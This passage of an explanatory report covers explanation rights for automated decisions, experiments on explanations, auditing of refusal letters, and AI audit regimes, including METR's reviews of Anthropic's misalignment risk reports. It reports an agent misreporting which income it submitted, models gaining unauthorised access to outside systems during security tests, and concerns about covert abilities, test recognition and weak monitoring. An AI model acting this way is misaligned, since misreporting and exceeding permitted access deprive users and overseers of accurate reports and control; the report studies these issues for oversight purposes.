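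This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted that condition broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. If its officers approve drafts in six seconds, the lender would find it hard to argue that people make its decisions.

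Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC concludes that this excludes every case the GDPR right covers. Article 86 would then matter most for decisions in which a person plays a real part. The two laws can place the duty to explain on different companies. In CK's case, the GDPR claim was against Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the score. Under Article 86, the phone operator would have to explain the refusal, and would need a contract obliging the scoring company to help.

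### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

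The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A US notice could therefore say only "existing debts", without the amount, the source of the figure or the change that would have reversed the decision.

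Under the commentary, a lender can also choose whether to compare a refused applicant with people at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. It then picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that group's average. Suppose the applicant gets no points for either debts or missed payments. People who narrowly passed average 70 points for debts and 50 for missed payments, while all applicants average 60 and 80. The first comparison ranks debts first, and the second ranks missed payments first. Both rankings are acceptable, and the order matters less if the lender names both factors.

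California has added a broader rule on automated decisions. Regulations from its privacy agency, approved in September 2025, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. If a person affected by such a decision asks, the business must explain the purpose of the automated decision-making technology, its logic and the outcome for that person. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

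The rule applies when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The lender's officer had that authority on 12 March but did not review the score, so the approval would probably not count. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Regulation B will therefore matter more for many lenders.

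### Experiments with people

These laws are based on the assumption that explanations help the people who receive them. Experimental results are mixed and depend heavily on whether the reader can use the explanation to check the output.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting what it would do. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

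Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 US clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray on which the model had relied. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
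|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A language model's fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) with 308 participants who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations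 made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

There is also good evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong answers. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easier to check, people were less likely to accept a wrong one. This fits the finding on sources, since sources and a marked route both give people something to check.

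For the lender's officers, this favours a screen that shows the draft's stated reason next to the leading factor in the score record. Fluent reasoning from the language model might only make them more willing to send the draft.

The experiments are less informative about refused applicants. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people an invented loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the option to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured perceived fairness, and a false explanation might produce the same feelings as a true one.

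None of these experiments measured whether explanations help people win appeals. The lender could test this by sending its current letter to 5,000 refused applicants and a more detailed one to another 5,000, chosen at random. Suppose 100 people in the first group appeal and 30 win, while 250 in the second group appeal and 50 win. The success rate per appeal is lower in the second group, at 20 per cent rather than 30, but 20 more people get their refusals corrected. The lender should therefore count successful appeals per letter sent, not per appeal.

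### Letting users inspect what an agent did

An applicant can also be the user of an AI system. Suppose someone asks a personal AI agent to apply for a loan. The agent reports, "I have submitted the application with your current income," but it took the income from an old payslip. The user cannot discover this from the report alone.

A good interface would let the user open a history of the agent's actions. For this application, the history might show that the agent opened a payslip from January, entered €2,100 as the monthly income and submitted the form at 09:06. The user could select the income figure to see the payslip it came from, then correct the form.

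The entries should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, because a model's account of its own work can be incomplete. In the rigged-tool case, the model's reply left out a discrepancy that a user with access to the tool's output could have seen.

A long task may involve hundreds of actions, and few people will read them all. The interface can list the consequential actions first, such as sending a form, spending money, deleting a file or sharing personal data, and keep the rest one click away. It should also show which actions the user can undo. Before an action that nobody can undo, the agent should pause and show the user exactly what it is about to send, because a history would come too late. Too many pauses would train users to approve everything, as the lender's officers do with their drafts.

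An auditor can test the interface by planting a wrong action in a practice task and counting how many users find it. This is a better measure than asking users whether they found the history helpful.

### Trade secrets, gaming, overload and other people's data

The Court of Justice has ruled that a lender cannot withhold everything on the grounds that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should receive. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

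A useful explanation can leave out most of what a competitor would want. The lender's letter contains two factors, the applicant's own data, and one alternative result, but no formula. The court's solution is slow, however. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK more information or a better reason for withholding it, and the parties were still arguing over enforcement when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

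Applicants might also use explanations to game the model. Someone who learns that debts of €7,000 would have been acceptable could pay off €4,200, which makes them a better risk, or move the debt into a relative's name, which may not reduce the risk. The lender can respond by checking the facts that are easiest to manipulate. Gaming is a greater concern in fraud detection, where a precise explanation could show a criminal what to change, and when someone collects many letters to work out the model's limits. In these cases, a lender can tell the applicant the factor and the disputed fact, and give the exact threshold only to the auditor.

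The apartment experiments support the objection that more information can overload people. A short letter with the main reasons, the facts behind them and a way to ask for more detail would reduce this risk. The letter should still include every main reason, especially any that the applicant might be able to disprove.

Explanations can also expose other people. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK would have contained other customers' data. The court again ruled that such data must go to the authority or a court for a decision. The lender can usually avoid the problem by describing its reference applicants as a group, if the group is large enough that nobody can identify a member. The auditor can examine the applicants' individual records confidentially.

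### Auditing the explanations themselves

CK had no practical way to check what the company told her, and most refused applicants are in the same position. An audit can check for them by comparing the letters they receive with the factors that drove their scores.

The lender's auditor can start with totals for the whole month. Software counts the factor that each letter names first and the factor that lowered each score most, using the same saved reference applicants throughout. These results are invented:

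| Factor | Lowered the score most | Named first in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 4,600 | 4,565 |
| Missed payments | 3,100 | 3,085 |
| Income | 1,900 | 1,890 |
| Time in current job | 400 | 460 |

Employment is named first in 60 more letters than it should be, so at least 60 of the 10,000 letters name the wrong factor first. There may be many more, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The totals therefore can't establish that the month meets the 99 per cent criterion. But the table does suggest checking the letters that name employment first, since at least 60 of those 460, or 13 per cent, must be wrong.

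The auditor then draws a random sample of letters, with extra ones from the employment group, and checks each in this order:

1. A reader who has not seen the score record writes down the reasons and facts that the letter gives. This prevents the reader from interpreting a vague phrase to fit the record.
2. A second person compares those reasons with the leading factors in the score record, and the facts with the applicant's data.
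3. The auditor recalculates the factors in a test copy of the scoring model. If the record itself is wrong, a letter can match it perfectly and still mislead the applicant.
4. People who do not work for the lender read some of the letters and say what they would check or dispute.

The last step can show that a letter is accurate but useless. If it says "credit obligations exceeded internal parameters", a reader may not realise that they should check the bureau's figure for their debts.

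The auditor should report separately on letters that name the wrong factor, leave out a main reason, contain a false fact or confuse readers, because each fault needs a different fix. The auditor should also break down the results by group. If letters to self-employed applicants are wrong three times as often as letters to other applicants, self-employed applicants are less likely to appeal successfully, even if the lender refuses both groups at the same rate.

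Finally, the auditor should sample the replies sent to people who asked for further explanation. A reply that only rewords the first letter can repeat its mistake. This would have happened to applicant 31847 if the lender had asked the language model to explain "short employment history" in simpler words.

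## Who carries out audits, and what audits have found and changed

Whoever audits the lender's letters must be allowed to open the score records and be willing to report what they contain. The lender's own auditor can open almost any file, but has more reason to be lenient than an outsider because they work for the company that sent the incorrect letters. An outside auditor sees only the files that the lender chooses to share or must share under a contract or law.

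### In-house, shared and outside auditors

Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, an outside firm that does the whole job, and a shared ("co-sourced") arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. Public bodies such as regulators also carry out audits. At the lender, the arrangements would differ as follows:

| Auditor | Independence | Knowledge | Access |
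|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Weakest, since the lender pays the salary | Knows the staff, the systems and past incidents, but may lack AI specialists | Broadest, and the data stay inside |
| Shared | Mixed, since outsiders do the testing but an employee sets their task | Combines both | Can differ from person to person |
| Outside firm | Stronger, though the lender still chooses and pays the firm | Has seen other companies' systems, but needs time to learn this one | Whatever the contract allows |
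| Public body | Strongest, since the lender can neither choose nor dismiss it | Varies, and technical staff may be scarce | Whatever the law allows |

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the shared arrangement because it allows tiered access. The lender's employee could read applicants' files while a hired statistician works on scores without names. But if the employee answers to the head of consumer lending, whose department sent the letters, a bad finding may never reach the board. Internal auditors therefore report directly to the board.

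Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that assesses safety controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for assessors could bring it business, but the example is fair. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a cooling-off period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor.

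### Outputs, records and internal access

Suppose a consumer group collects 500 refusal letters from volunteers. It can find letters that contradict one another or give reasons nobody could check. Where the law allows, it could also send pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the lender refuses 60 of 200 older applicants and 40 of 200 younger ones, the group has good evidence of unequal treatment without seeing the model. But it cannot tell whether the score or the loan officers caused the difference, or whether any letter names the factor that lowered the score most.

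An auditor with logs and documents can compare each letter with its score record and discover that an engineer changed the search wording on 9 March without approval. The auditor's findings are reliable only if the lender recorded events truthfully and handed over the complete file.

Full internal access lets the auditor run the system, change one input at a time, question the officers and choose which files to open. The auditor needed this access to find that a missing policy passage probably caused the wrong reason in application 31847, because the finding came from replays. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that access to an AI model's internal workings allows stronger tests, and that documents about its development help auditors decide what to test. An auditor with full access to one system may still never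 learn that the lender runs a second one.

### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues use such differences to define four AI assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
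| 2, moderate | Months; part of the system's internals, safety documents, incident records, interviews | Negligence; a company's selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and to decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring |
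| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor could say that they repeated the company's own tests and got the same results. Auditors at these first two levels can uncover mistakes, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

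Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 and, with enough investment, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

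Higher levels also reduce what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. The lender's auditor might correctly approve the main loan system but miss that branches use an older model for small loans. The auditor might also test a copy with different settings from the system in use, or confirm that the public service is well protected but overlook badly protected internal files behind it.

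The level indicates how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Readers may well mistake the level for a safety grade, so an audit report should give the level and the conclusion together.

### One finding from evidence to retest

An audit changes something only if someone acts on the findings. In the March sample, the lender's auditor estimated that 253 of the 10,000 refusal letters named the wrong factor. The entry in the findings register might look like this:

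| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,000 letters read, 208 of them wrong; estimated rate for the month 2.5 per cent (2.2 to 3.5) |
| Criterion | No more than 1 per cent |
| Causes | Unapproved change to the search wording on 9 March; officers approve drafts without opening the score record |
| Severity | High: more than twice the limit, and a false reason can keep an applicant from disputing the true one |
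| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Deadlines | 30 June: restore the search wording. 31 July: block changes that lack an approval. 31 August: show officers the leading factor beside each draft |
| Retest | October, by the auditor, on September's letters |

The repairs protect future applicants but don't help those who already received a wrong letter. The auditor identified 208 of these people, and the lender can write to them at once. The wrong letters sent to the other 45 or so are among the 9,000 that nobody read. The search fault continued after March, so the lender also has to check the letters from April to June.

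If the auditor uses the 299-letter test in October, a single error will keep the finding open, even if the repair worked well. If only 0.3 per cent of letters are now wrong, the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.997²⁹⁹, or 41 per cent, so the repaired system would fail more often than not. The auditor can get the same 95 per cent confidence from 773 letters with no more than three errors, and the repaired system would pass that test about 80 per cent of the time. Reading 773 letters takes eight working days instead of three.

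The auditor should test the new approval block by attempting an unapproved change to the search wording in a test copy and confirming that the system rejects it. Good letters in September do not prove that the block works, because perhaps nobody tried to change the wording that month.

### When management accepts the risk

The head of consumer lending might reply that a new system arrives in January and that repairing the old one is not worth the money. Managers may accept such a risk. The auditor cannot order the repair, but under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a chief audit executive who thinks that managers have accepted too much risk must raise the matter with senior management and, if that fails, with the board.

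The error rate is still 2.5 per cent after managers accept the finding, and the register should show who accepted it, why and until what date. After that date, the acceptance lapses and someone has to decide again. Managers also cannot waive other people's rights. If the law requires the lender to give true reasons, letters that give false ones are still unlawful even if the board accepts the chance of a fine.

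The board should also know that applicants bear the risk. About 1,500 of them would receive a wrong reason from July to December, while the lender saves the cost of the repair. A temporary measure may be cheap enough to change the decision. An officer could read the 400 or so letters a month that the lender's checking software flags, which takes about 33 hours, and correct the wrong ones before they go out. Roughly 48 wrong letters would remain, or 0.5 per cent, which is within the limit.

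### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 created one of the first compulsory audit schemes for commercial AI tools. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates or employees must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same ratio of selection rates as in the Barcelona audit for each sex and ethnic group.

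The law sets no minimum for this ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.25. An employer that publishes this figure complies with the audit rule, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked how employers responded. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

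The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers initially decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime. Auditors had trouble obtaining data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

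The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line about such tools, 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

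The low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because most candidates cannot tell that a tool rejected them, and the city misdirected many of those who might have called. The 17 cases are only potential violations, but one review found 1 case and another found 17 at the same companies, which shows how much a result can depend on who does the review and how thorough it is.

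### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the central government's spending and management, had far better access. Its audit framework, published in *Understanding Algorithms* (2021), covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to systems ranging from simple decision rules to more complex models.

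Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Faults in the other six included weak control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias, and a risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in the Crime Anticipation System, which they used to predict where and when crimes were likely.

The result is historical now, but the audit's design is still a good one. The auditors published their criteria beforehand, applied the same criteria to every system, and named the systems that failed. The two-thirds failure rate among the nine selected systems cannot be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

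In October 2024, the court published a broader survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government*, for which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The court did not retest the six algorithms it had found faulty in 2022, so the survey cannot show whether they had improved. Its results suggest that the first audit had not made risk assessment routine across the government.

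### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Audits of frontier models address a different kind of question, because the harm developers most want to rule out has not yet happened. Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviews them. The first such review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first level 1 audits. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

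Three later reviews show how METR's judgement of the risk differed from its judgement of the evidence:

| Review | What METR could see | Level of risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI that automates research and development | The report and other non-public material | Very low | The evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, on misaligned models | The internal report only | Low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
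| November 2026, on AI that automates research and development | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Low | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey about what the model could do because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The sample size probably mattered more than the miscount. If all ten people in a survey say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With nine answers, the limit rises only to 28 per cent.

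METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR reviewed the revised version too.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also listed limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

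Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

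If limited ability keeps the risk low, the favourable verdict becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even with the same safeguards. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing.

The November review came from a high-access assessment. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews cover different risks, so we cannot conclude from comparing them that greater access made METR more critical.

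Preparing for an outside review can expose faults before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and the scan found no further cases of similar severity.

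METR's request led to the discovery of the fault indirectly, by prompting Anthropic's staff to re-examine how they had chosen the evidence. The wider scan is reassuring only as far as its first stage was reliable, because Claude did not review the transcripts that stage passed over.

### Present arrangements for frontier developers

On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), a Japanese journalist, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company provided hardware and a place to work. Unlike in the earlier review of misalignment risk, Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

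OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements come closer to the second and third assurance levels than earlier ones did, at least in the access they give auditors. The third level also requires that the auditor has authority to examine any area of concern and is paid by someone other than the company. A company that can end the arrangement still has considerable power over the auditor, whatever the auditor publishes.

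The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document of 29 September 2026, asks more companies to accept outside checks. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
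- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that the company fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord resembles ordinary corporate auditing, and its second and fourth layers cover the follow-up that audits often lack. But it is voluntary. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the practices and will meet regularly to set standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies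 could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet.

### The dispute over false assurance

Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing more audit standards can do harm. If many inconsistent standards exist and companies ignore most of them, a company can point to an audit that means very little. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes.

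Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises related doubts about auditing frontier AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks that outside evaluators can play a valuable role, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

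Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR as an auditor as well as to the methods. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

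METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that it does not merely approve what the company writes. But METR cannot make Anthropic fix the problems it finds. Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank.

Defenders of auditing reply that nobody can write good standards without experience of real audits. Brundage and colleagues call for pilots of the higher levels for this reason. They also accept much of the critics' case, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. Their 2026 proposal would also create work for some of the people who signed it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, and of the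 AI Underwriting Company, which sells its audit standard as part of a commercial offering that Desai praises.

New York provides the best evidence for the critics. The law required audits before there was agreement on who could carry them out, and it set no result that a tool had to achieve. But the main failure was that few audits were made public, along with weak enforcement. With 18 published reports among 391 employers, few candidates can have been falsely reassured by one. Better standards alone would not have made employers publish their audits.

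The Dutch audit gives some support to both sides. It found specific faults in six systems, as defenders would expect, but the auditors had published their framework beforehand. They also worked for a public body that did not depend on the agencies' goodwill.

METR's reviews are the closest test of auditing without settled standards. METR found faults in Anthropic's evidence, and one of them led to a revised report. The reviews also carry the danger that the critics describe, because the summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" is true but sounds far more reassuring than the full October review. METR reduced this danger by stating its doubts about the evidence as prominently as its agreement with the conclusion.

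The two camps now want much the same institution and disagree mainly about whether audits should begin before it exists. Judging by the record so far, early audits are worth having when the auditor can publish an unfavourable judgement of the evidence and show how much access it had. The case for making audits compulsory this early is weaker. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid New York's mistakes by settling who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, and who checks that companies act on the findings.
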